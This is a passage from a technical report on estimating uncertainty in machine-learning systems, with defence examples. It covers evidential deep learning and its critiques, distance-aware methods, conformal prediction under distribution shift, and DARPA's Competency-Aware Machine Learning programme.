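Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed the best-known version for classifiers. The US Army Research Laboratory, where Kaplan worked, and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the research. Sensoy and colleagues replaced softmax, the last step of an ordinary classifier, with a function that outputs a number for each class, zero or higher, and treated these numbers as counts of evidence. If K is the number of classes and E is the total evidence, then

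uncertainty = K ÷ (E + K)

probability of a class = (evidence for that class + 1) ÷ (E + K)

With three classes, the formulas give:

| Evidence for tank, truck, bus | Probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier could not distinguish them. The network has found no evidence for any class in the first row, and plenty of evidence, split equally among the three classes, in the second.

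The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. With no evidence, every way of dividing the probability among tank, truck and bus is equally likely. With a count of 27 for "tank", the distribution is concentrated around a tank probability of 0.93, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

During training, the penalty for each image is the squared error averaged over this distribution:

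penalty = Σ (y − p)² + Σ p(1 − p) ÷ (E + K + 1)

Here p is the probability of a class, y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and the sums run over the classes. A further term penalises evidence for wrong classes. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, which gives the network time to learn to classify images it gets wrong at first.

Sensoy and colleagues tested the method on small networks. On five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the evidential network was 83% accurate, compared with 76% for an ordinary network, 79% for an ensemble and 84% for dropout. On images from the other five categories, its predictions were much less certain than those of the other methods, as they should be. The same happened when networks trained on digits were given letters. These two comparisons covered only unfamiliar images, so a network that gave uncertain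 predictions for every image would also have done well. But when they rejected the most uncertain answers on familiar images, accuracy rose, so those answers were wrong more often than the rest.

### Evidence for a quantity

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to quantities such as distance. Their network outputs a prediction and three other numbers, ν, α and β, which give two variances:

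aleatoric variance = β ÷ (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β ÷ (ν × (α − 1))

ν works like a count of imaginary measurements behind the prediction. If β is 8 and α is 3, the aleatoric variance is 4. The epistemic variance is 4 if ν is 1 and 0.04 if ν is 100. Training rewards a good fit to the data and penalises evidence in proportion to the size of the error. An engineer sets the penalty's weight. Amini and colleagues found that a weight of zero made the network overconfident and too high a weight made it too uncertain, and they named tuning as one of the method's main limitations.

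On nine standard datasets, the method did about as well as ensembles and dropout, or better, on a score that rewards giving high probability to the true value. It took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3 to 4 for the other two, even though those ran their five samples in parallel. Amini and colleagues also trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs of rooms. The evidential network had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout, and its uncertainty rose when it received outdoor driving scenes.

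### Why labels do not teach uncertainty

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argued that this kind of training cannot produce correct epistemic uncertainty. For example, an ordinary classifier can learn from a record of tosses that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, because penalties such as the Brier score are lowest on average when the output matches the true frequency. But the record doesn't show how unsure someone should be about the 70%. To learn a distribution over possible frequencies in the same way, the network would need examples of the coin having different frequencies, and the coin has only one. There is also no single correct degree of uncertainty to learn, because it depends on what the learner assumed before seeing any tosses.

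The second part of Sensoy's penalty shrinks as the network outputs more evidence, whatever its prediction. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the penalty is therefore lowest for a prediction of 0.7 with infinite evidence. The best output is the same after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, so a network that minimised this penalty perfectly would be completely certain after ten tosses that the probability of heads is 0.7.

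A term that penalises evidence prevents this, but the weight of that term determines how much uncertainty remains. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and calculated which distribution had the lowest penalty. The table gives that distribution's entropy in bits, from 0 for complete certainty to about 10 for complete ignorance.

| Weight of the extra term | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
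|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

After 1,000 tosses, the result can be anything from complete certainty to 8.2 bits, depending on a setting unrelated to the coin.

With the higher weights, uncertainty at least falls as the tosses accumulate, probably because of how the simulation applied the extra term. Multiplying the number of tosses by a hundred has the same effect as dividing the weight by a hundred, as one would expect if the simulation counted the term once for the whole record of tosses. Evidential networks add the term for every training image, so its influence grows with the data.

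Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the consequence. For several common versions of the method, the best output for a familiar image is

evidence for a class = true probability of that class ÷ weight of the extra term

The total evidence is then 1 divided by the weight. With three classes and a weight of 0.1, the total is 10 and the uncertainty is 3 ÷ 13, or 0.23. With a weight of 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.03. The formula does not include the number of training images. Shen and colleagues found that Sensoy's squared-error penalty also leads to a fixed target, though without such a simple formula. The version they analysed penalises all evidence, whereas Sensoy's penalises only evidence for the wrong classes.

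They confirmed the prediction by training evidential networks on larger and larger sets of images. Accuracy on test images improved, but the epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The aleatoric uncertainty changed with the weight, although it is supposed to depend only on the images.

Shen and colleagues also found an error in Bengs's proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as zero when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive weight rules out complete certainty. The method is still flawed, because the weight still determines how much uncertainty there is.

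### Ranking cases and measuring uncertainty

Evidential networks are good at detecting unfamiliar images, even though their uncertainty seems to have little to do with the amount of data. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them to a known type of detector, which is trained to give familiar inputs a high total score and unfamiliar inputs a low one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, reducing the weight of the extra term generally improved detection, even though it made the networks more certain about familiar images.

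Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, point out that such tests only require the uncertainty to be higher for one input than for another. That is enough for an analyst deciding which images to check first, but not for a rule that accepts any answer with a probability above 0.8 of being right, or for a Kalman filter, which uses the size of the variance to weight a measurement.

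Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, had reached a similar conclusion about Amini's method. The fit to the data depends on β and ν only through the width of the predicted distribution:

width² = β × (1 + ν) ÷ (α × ν)

If α = 2, β = 9 and ν = 1, the squared width is 9, and the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 9. If β is instead 1.64 and ν is 0.1, the squared width is still 9, but the aleatoric variance is 1.64 and the epistemic variance is 16.4. Both settings fit the data equally well, so the penalty on evidence favours the smaller ν, whatever the true variances are.

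Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a curve with added noise that had a standard deviation of 3. The networks' estimate of the noise peaked at about 0.7. The overall width of the predicted distribution was close to 3, so the networks got the total about right but divided it wrongly between noise and epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty still rose where there were no training points, which they traced to the speed of learning, because large errors early in training push ν down faster. They called the method a heuristic and recommended using the overall width as the estimate of noise.

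Shen and colleagues' remedy again uses several networks, but only during training. An engineer trains each on a different random part of the data, then trains one more network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this was among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images and finding wrong answers, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the data increased. A drone would carry only the last network and run it once per frame. If the original networks all gave the same wrong answer, though, the last network would learn to reproduce it.

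### The case for using them anyway

Defenders have answered some of these criticisms. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as "an intentional design choice". The design does not guarantee this, however, because a network trained only on familiar images can output any amount of evidence for an unfamiliar one. Other researchers responded to this weakness by estimating how common each input's features are in the training data. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) fixes a different fault, in which the network stops learning from examples where its uncertainty is very high.

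*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies the method to clicks on search results. It accepts the theoretical objection but treats the output as a useful proxy, and it uses an entropy term and early stopping to keep the network from becoming completely certain.

The best evidence for the method comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which compared 19 ways of estimating uncertainty. On ImageNet, most methods were about as good as an ordinary network at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. The two evidential methods were considerably better, but they were also less accurate. This cancelled their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues measured accuracy after setting aside the most uncertain answers.

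### Distance from the training data

In Launchbury's picture of clumps and boundaries, a photograph far from every clump may also be far from any boundary, and an ordinary network then classifies it with high confidence. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that uncertainty should reflect distance from the training data as well as from the boundary.

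Distances between raw images mean little, because moving a vehicle a few pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values. Distance-aware methods compare features instead, which are the numbers a network calculates just before its final layer. But a network that has learned to separate tanks from trucks may discard every other detail, so an unfamiliar launcher can have features close to those of tanks. To prevent this, engineers restrict how much the layers can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs.

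*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which gives each class a centre in the space of features. An input's score for a class falls with its distance from that centre. In a simplified version, the score is exp(−distance² ÷ 2), which gives 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An unfamiliar launcher can therefore get a low score for every class, which is impossible with softmax because its probabilities must add up to 1. DUQ took 25% longer per prediction than an ordinary network but was about four times faster than an ensemble of five. Training took almost as long as for the ensemble, at 103 seconds per pass through the data against 105.

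*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch distances and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method, DDU, which keeps softmax and the restriction on the layers, then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class after training. Epistemic uncertainty is high when an input's features have low density under these distributions, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty. DDU outperformed DUQ and SNGP on epistemic uncertainty and matched ensembles on several tests with unfamiliar images.

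Later tests gave mixed results. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not train properly on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the researchers changed how it restricts distances and tuned it carefully. After these changes, DUQ scored 88.7 out of 100 at detecting photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar images, compared with 89.6 for DDU and 82.9 for ensembles. But in Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, DDU was the worst method at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones, scoring 67.5, where guessing would score 50.

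The two results may not conflict. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so its features may stay close to those of other dogs, while a house number resembles nothing in the training data. The best method in Mucsányi and colleagues' test, Mahalanobis, also measures distance between features, but it had been trained to detect exactly that level of corruption, and its advantage disappeared at the next level. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites further evidence that the reliability of single-run methods depends on the network's design and training.

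### Can the two kinds be measured separately?

DDU, evidential networks and the entropy formula used with ensembles all produce separate figures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An armed force can use the two figures to help choose between a better camera and more training pictures only if one figure can be high while the other is low.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that this rarely happens. They applied the entropy formula to 12 methods on ImageNet and ranked the images by each of the two figures it produced. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 would mean they were identical. Some correlation is natural, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. They estimated that this could account for at most 0.45, using a related formula that gave similarly high correlations.

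Using two unrelated methods, the Mahalanobis method and an ordinary network's uncertainty, gave a better separation. The correlation between their estimates was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues measured true ambiguity by how much people disagreed when labelling the same image. The ordinary network's uncertainty followed that disagreement to some extent, while the Mahalanobis figure was unrelated to it. The Mahalanobis method had been tuned to one level of corruption, so the pair is promising but not yet a finished tool.

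*Position* (2025), a paper about language-model agents, concludes from this and similar evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be split exactly. It cites a study in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates performed about equally well, both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement among human labellers.

Other researchers think the trouble starts with the definitions. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear only within a chosen model. A coin toss, for example, is random to a gambler but partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact position and speed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more than two ideas, and proposes defining uncertainty in terms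 of the decision at hand. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the distinction. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of each label given the input, and accepts that measuring additional variables could reduce it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. One defines it as the disagreement term in the entropy formula, and the other as whatever uncertainty more training data would remove. Suppose an enemy has covered a row of identical vehicles with netting, and they are equally likely to be all launchers or all lorries. A million more overhead pictures, labelled by analysts who cannot see under the netting either, would leave the odds at fifty-fifty, though one look from the ground would identify every vehicle. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic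 by the first definition but not epistemic at all by the second.

A high epistemic figure therefore doesn't show that more data of the same kind will help. Simpson's recogniser had learned from angled views, and thousands more of them might not have improved its answers about overhead images. Its developers would have needed to know which new observations would reduce the uncertainty, and neither figure contains that information.

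## Conformal prediction: answer sets with a guaranteed error rate

An uncertainty score can rank images usefully even when its size means little, as the tests of evidential networks showed. Conformal prediction turns such a score into a set of possible answers, such as "tank or truck", that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, for example 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. Its most common version works with any trained network without retraining, but the guarantee fails if the cases in use differ from those used to set the threshold.

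### The procedure

An engineer sets aside labelled cases that the network did not see in training. Each gets a score for how badly the network's output fits the right answer. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right label, so a launcher that the network called a launcher with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.7. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the kth as the threshold. With n held-out cases and an error rate of α,

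k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the software reports every label that scores no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, it reports every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Image | Tank | Truck | Bus | Reported set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Tank |
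| Distant | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Tank, truck |
| Murky | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Tank, truck, bus |

In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer.

The same steps work for a quantity such as distance. The score is the size of the error, and the result is an interval. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) also describes dividing each error by the network's own estimate of its standard deviation. The camera network in the Kalman filter example reported a variance of 1 when the true variance was 9. If its errors are Gaussian, 90% of them are smaller than about 4.9, so the engineer can replace the ±1.6 interval that the reported variance implies with a calibrated interval of roughly ±4.9, without knowing why the network was overconfident.

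### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee follows from ranking the new image's score for its true label together with the 99 held-out scores. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. In that case, it is no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score, and the set contains the right label. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

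The argument requires no assumption about the network. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly and the sample is small. A bad model produces bigger sets. If its scores are random noise, each set is a random collection of labels, just large enough to include the right one 90% of the time.

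The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. Random draws from a single source meet this condition, but the test of Simpson's target recogniser did not. Sets containing only the recogniser's top label might have had 90% coverage on familiar views. If it labelled only 25% of the overhead images correctly, those sets would have had 25% coverage on those images.

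The guarantee holds even for small samples, but it can be useless. With eight held-out cases and an error rate of 10%, the rule calls for the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to contain every label. Avoiding this at an error rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out cases, and there may not be that many pictures of a new enemy launcher.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of held-out cases an engineer could draw. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that 1,000 cases typically give a true coverage between 88% and 92%. By the same formula, the standard deviation with 99 cases is about three percentage points, so an unlucky draw could give 84% coverage without the engineer knowing.

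### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose a tenth of the images show snow. The sets contain the right answer for 95% of the clear images and 45% of the snowy ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as guaranteed, but a unit that spends the winter in the mountains gets sets that miss the right answer more often than not. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which sets that always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10% still meet the guarantee.

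Small sets can also be less reliable than the overall coverage rate. If coverage is 90% overall and a fifth of the images get a set with every possible label, those sets cannot be wrong. All the errors then fall on the other four-fifths, whose sets are right only 87.5% of the time. An operator who sees "tank" alone and assumes a 90% chance of a tank is slightly too confident.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a mix of 90% ordinary and 10% corrupted photographs. Standard conformal sets reached 90% coverage overall but fell below that on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The paper judged reliability on each image by how often the classifier was right on the 50 most similar images.

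### Why no method can promise 90% for every image

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that without further assumptions, only uninformative sets can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends this result.

Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for every image, whatever the data distribution, and is given an image of an aircraft. The held-out data almost certainly do not contain that exact image, so they are equally consistent with the aircraft being 10 km away and with it being, for this image alone, 500 km away. The guarantee must hold in both cases, so the interval must include each of these distances with a probability of at least 90%. The same is true of every other distance, which makes the interval's average length infinite. With three labels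 instead of distances, the same reasoning gives an average of at least 2.7 labels per set.

In practice, most people would assume that similar images have similar answers, which rules out the strange worlds. But this adds an assumption about the data, and conformal prediction was appealing because it needed almost none.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the cases. A crude way to meet it is to use sets with 99% coverage overall. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the cases, that tenth has an error rate of 10%. But sets with 99% coverage are usually very large, and they proved that no method can do essentially better. They also found a workable compromise, which guarantees coverage only for groups of a restricted kind, such as patients who resemble each other.

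### A separate threshold for each group

If the engineer knows in advance which groups matter, the simplest fix is to run the procedure separately for each. Snowy images get a threshold from held-out snowy images, clear images get one from held-out clear images, and both groups have at least 90% coverage. The software has to identify which group a new image belongs to, and each group needs enough labelled cases. Splitting 1,000 cases by weather, time of day and type of sensor soon leaves some groups with very few.

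Engineers can also set a separate threshold for each label. The software tests "launcher" against the launcher threshold and "bus" against the bus threshold, so it doesn't need the image's true label. If the launcher threshold is 0.97, any image with a launcher probability of at least 0.03 gets "launcher" in its set. Real launchers then have 90% coverage, however rare they are. This also holds if launchers become more common, as long as pictures of launchers look the same as before.

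Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, focus on cases where a classifier is confident and wrong. They adjust the sets using the classifier's confidence on each image and an estimate of how far the classifier departs from the best possible one on that image. On several image datasets, this generally brought coverage within groups closer to the target, but the impossibility result still applies.

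### Weighting for a known shift

Suppose the unit moves to a place where half the images are snowy. The single threshold that gave 95% coverage on clear images and 45% on snowy ones now gives 70% overall. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed how to restore the 90% in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each held-out case gets a weight:

weight = how common such inputs are in use ÷ how common they were among the held-out cases

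Each snowy case gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each clear case gets 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56. The threshold is roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases. For safety, the method also includes the new image's weight and treats its score as infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils. They repeated the test with 5,000 random splits of the data and produced a shift by favouring certain values of two of the five inputs.

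| Test data | Method | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Standard | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Standard | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true weights known | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, weights estimated | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell the held-out inputs from the new ones. This requires pictures from the new place but no labels, so it suits a force that has just arrived. But estimating the weights is much harder with images than with inputs of five numbers. One of the two classifiers they used also had an advantage because the artificial shift had exactly the form that classifier assumes.

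Weighting also reduces the effective number of held-out cases. By a rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues cite, 1,000 cases with the snow weights are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones, so the coverage varies more from one calibration to the next. If the held-out cases included no snow, weighting could not correct for its absence.

The method also assumes that the relation between an image and its right answer has not changed. An enemy who starts hiding launchers under the netting that used to cover lorries breaks that assumption. The images may look the same as before, in which case every weight stays at 1 and coverage falls without any sign in the unlabelled images. Cauchois and colleagues make the sets large enough to maintain coverage under any shift up to a given size, but someone has to choose that size in advance.

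### Adjusting the threshold as answers come in

Gibbs and Candès dropped assumptions about the shift altogether in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method needs to find out the right answer after each prediction. It then changes the error rate that sets the threshold:

new setting = old setting + γ × (target error rate − miss)

A set scores 1 if it leaves out the right answer, which is a miss, and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value they used, each success raises the setting by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. A lower setting means larger sets. One miss for every nine successes leaves the setting unchanged, so the miss rate settles at the target.

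The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. If the setting falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the setting rises. This keeps the setting within or close to the range from 0 to 1, which limits how far the total number of misses can depart from the target. With these values, the average error rate after T predictions is within 181 ÷ T of the target. After 1,000 predictions, the error rate could still be as high as 28%. Guaranteeing a rate within one percentage point of the target takes about 18,000 predictions.

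In practice the method can do much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of about two years. Coverage stayed near 90% for all 12, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed setting failed badly. A larger γ reacts faster but makes the sets swing between too small and too large.

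This guarantee is weaker than the original one, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. A program that reported every label nine times in ten and none the tenth time would also meet it. The US Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office helped fund a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), but feedback can be hard to get in military uses. A later radar reading may give a tracker an aircraft's true position, but confirmation of a target's identity may take weeks or never come.

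### Aircraft and spacecraft

Engineers have begun to apply conformal prediction in aviation. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) adds a margin to the box a detector draws around a runway, so that the box contains the whole runway at a chosen rate. The aircraft's estimated position depends on that box, but the guarantee does not extend to the landing. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a predictive model and a comparison with the most similar past cases.

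Prediction sets can be small enough to be useful even when data are scarce. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the simplest score reached its 90% coverage target with sets of about two of the seven possible labels. More complex scores had higher coverage but larger sets.

Exchangeability is harder to obtain in space, where labelled real images are rare. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) deals with networks that learn to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from simulated images but must work on real ones. A threshold set using simulated images guarantees coverage only on other simulated images.

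No coverage figures from a military system in the field appear to be public. Coverage would be simple to check if someone could establish the right answers. Prediction sets with 90% coverage should miss the right answer in about 10 of 100 new cases, and 30 misses would be clear evidence that the guarantee no longer held.

### Do sets help people decide?

Even when a set has the right coverage, someone still has to choose one answer from it. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested whether sets help people choose (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). They recruited 450 people online and divided them equally among three tasks. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets. The two kinds of set had about the same coverage, so the main difference was that conformal sets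 were smaller on average and grew when the model was uncertain.

The table gives the improvement in accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Model's own accuracy | Average conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs (20 labels) | 83.3% | 1.68 labels | 0.8 | 0.5 |
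| Emotions in Reddit comments (10 labels) | 67.2% | 2.49 labels | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names in Wikipedia sentences (20 labels) | 91.1% | 1.82 labels | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. They helped most when they contained a single label. When Cresswell and colleagues made the sets for Reddit comments slightly larger, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

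Those Reddit figures also show a limit of human review. People with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, but the model alone was right 67.2%. On the Wikipedia task, too, the model was more accurate than the people it was helping. On the photographs, people were more accurate than the model even without help, although they saw each picture for only 0.22 seconds. Where the model was weak, as with bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

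Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, very close to the coverage shown on screen. That is sensible when the stated coverage is true. The trial did not include shifted data, but people who follow the stated figure this closely may keep trusting the sets after the actual coverage has dropped. The participants were also members of the public, and they learned the right answer after every choice, which most analysts do not.

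Earlier work had not established whether giving people a prediction set is better than giving them no help. According to Cresswell and colleagues, Straitouri and colleagues (2023) proposed making experts choose only from the set and searched for the error rate that would make them most accurate, but they used algorithms in place of human experts. A follow-up by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested people, but it compared those who had to choose from the set with those who could go outside it, so it did not answer the question either.

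Cresswell and colleagues deliberately withheld the model's probabilities, so their trial does not show whether a set is more useful than a calibrated confidence. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined. An operator who would accept a label only at a probability above 0.99 cannot apply that rule to the set "launcher, bus", because the 90% applies to the sets on average and the set gives no probability for the bus.

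## Competency-Aware Machine Learning: systems that state what they can do

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML), announced in January 2019, aimed to estimate how well a learning system would perform before it started a task. A commander choosing between two robots for a night patrol, for example, needs that estimate before either sets out. A confidence score or a conformal set doesn't provide it, because each describes one answer to one input. The programme's manager, Jiangying Zhou, wanted a machine that could report both "I do well in these conditions" and "I don't have a lot of experience in those conditions".

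DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. If each count is a single identification, the second car is the better choice. A record of 98 right out of 99 suggests a true accuracy between about 94% and almost 100%, while 900 out of 1,000 suggests 88% to 92%. A record of 10 out of 10 would be less reassuring, because the true accuracy could be as low as 69%.

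### The programme

DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* sets out four technical areas:

- **Experience.** The system keeps a memory of the conditions it has met, including some that nobody specified in advance.
- **Task strategies.** The system summarises its own behaviour as general patterns and works out what controls them. DARPA's example for a self-driving car is "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly".
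- **Competency statements.** The system combines its experience and strategies into a description of its expected performance that people can understand.
- **Demonstrations.** Researchers test the results on Defense Department platforms.

Four companies won contracts in the autumn of 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. Raytheon BBN received $6 million, Teledyne $5.4 million, BAE Systems $4.9 million and SRI International $4.7 million. The plan was for three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

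### How competence differs from confidence

A system's competence is its ability to do a task under stated conditions, judged by a standard that someone has chosen. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery truck that has to avoid a gang of thieves. A statement of its competence might be that it can do so over 80 km, with a 200 kg load and a top speed of 50 km/h, as long as the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C. If the load doubles or the customer wants faster delivery, the same software may no longer be competent.

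Accurate confidence in single outputs is not enough to show whether a system can complete a whole task. Suppose a robot detects each obstacle with probability 0.99 and reports a confidence of 0.99. If the errors are independent, it has a 95% chance of detecting all the obstacles on a route with five of them, but only a 37% chance on a route with 100. An operator who requires a 90% chance of success should send it on the first route but not the second, even though its confidence is calibrated on both.

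### MindfuL

BAE Systems developed MindfuL with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MindfuL monitors a separate learned system and compares the current surroundings with that system's past experience. The first version could detect when the monitored system had entered an environment it was not trained for, according to BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020). BAE wanted later versions to report, for example, that a system had navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and to recommend that a person take over. Whether a person should take over depends on how much accuracy the task requires, and 80% might be enough for a lawnmower.

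*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a test of MindfuL on simulated driving. The monitored system, based on the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, estimated the distance to obstacles. The car had to manoeuvre when an obstacle was within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in a robot simulator, in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

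They then measured the network's performance, such as its average squared error in distance, and its strategy, meaning a group of similar activation patterns inside the network. If the network normally uses strategy 1 in darkness but responds to a dark image with strategy 8, which it otherwise uses only in sunshine, something is probably wrong.

Planer and Sierchio used a topic model to find out which conditions matter. Researchers first built such models for text, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together and each document is a mixture of topics. In MindfuL, the topics are conditions, so one image might be 70% "darkness" and 30% "rain". The model also learned from the performance and strategy measurements, which steered it towards conditions that affect the network, because a condition that doesn't change the distance estimates is of little use in a competency report. Further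 models predicted performance and strategy from each image's mixture of conditions.

One of the programme's four metrics was coverage, meaning the share of relevant conditions that the system identifies. In conformal prediction, the same word means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer.

| Metric | What it measures | BAE's result | Result under a looser test |
|---|---|---|---|
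| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that govern performance | Above 95% | |
| Correctness | How often it predicts the network's strategy correctly | 90% | 100% |
| Fidelity | How well its performance estimates match actual performance | 80% | 99% |
| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No score given | |

The 90% correctness score is for naming the single strategy the network will use, and the 100% score is for predicting how often it will use each one. Both scores could reflect the same knowledge. If the network uses strategy 1 on 90% of dark images and strategy 2 on the rest, always naming strategy 1 for those images is right 90% of the time. A forecast of "90% strategy 1, 10% strategy 2" is 100% correct, but an operator still can't tell from it which strategy the network will use on the next dark image.

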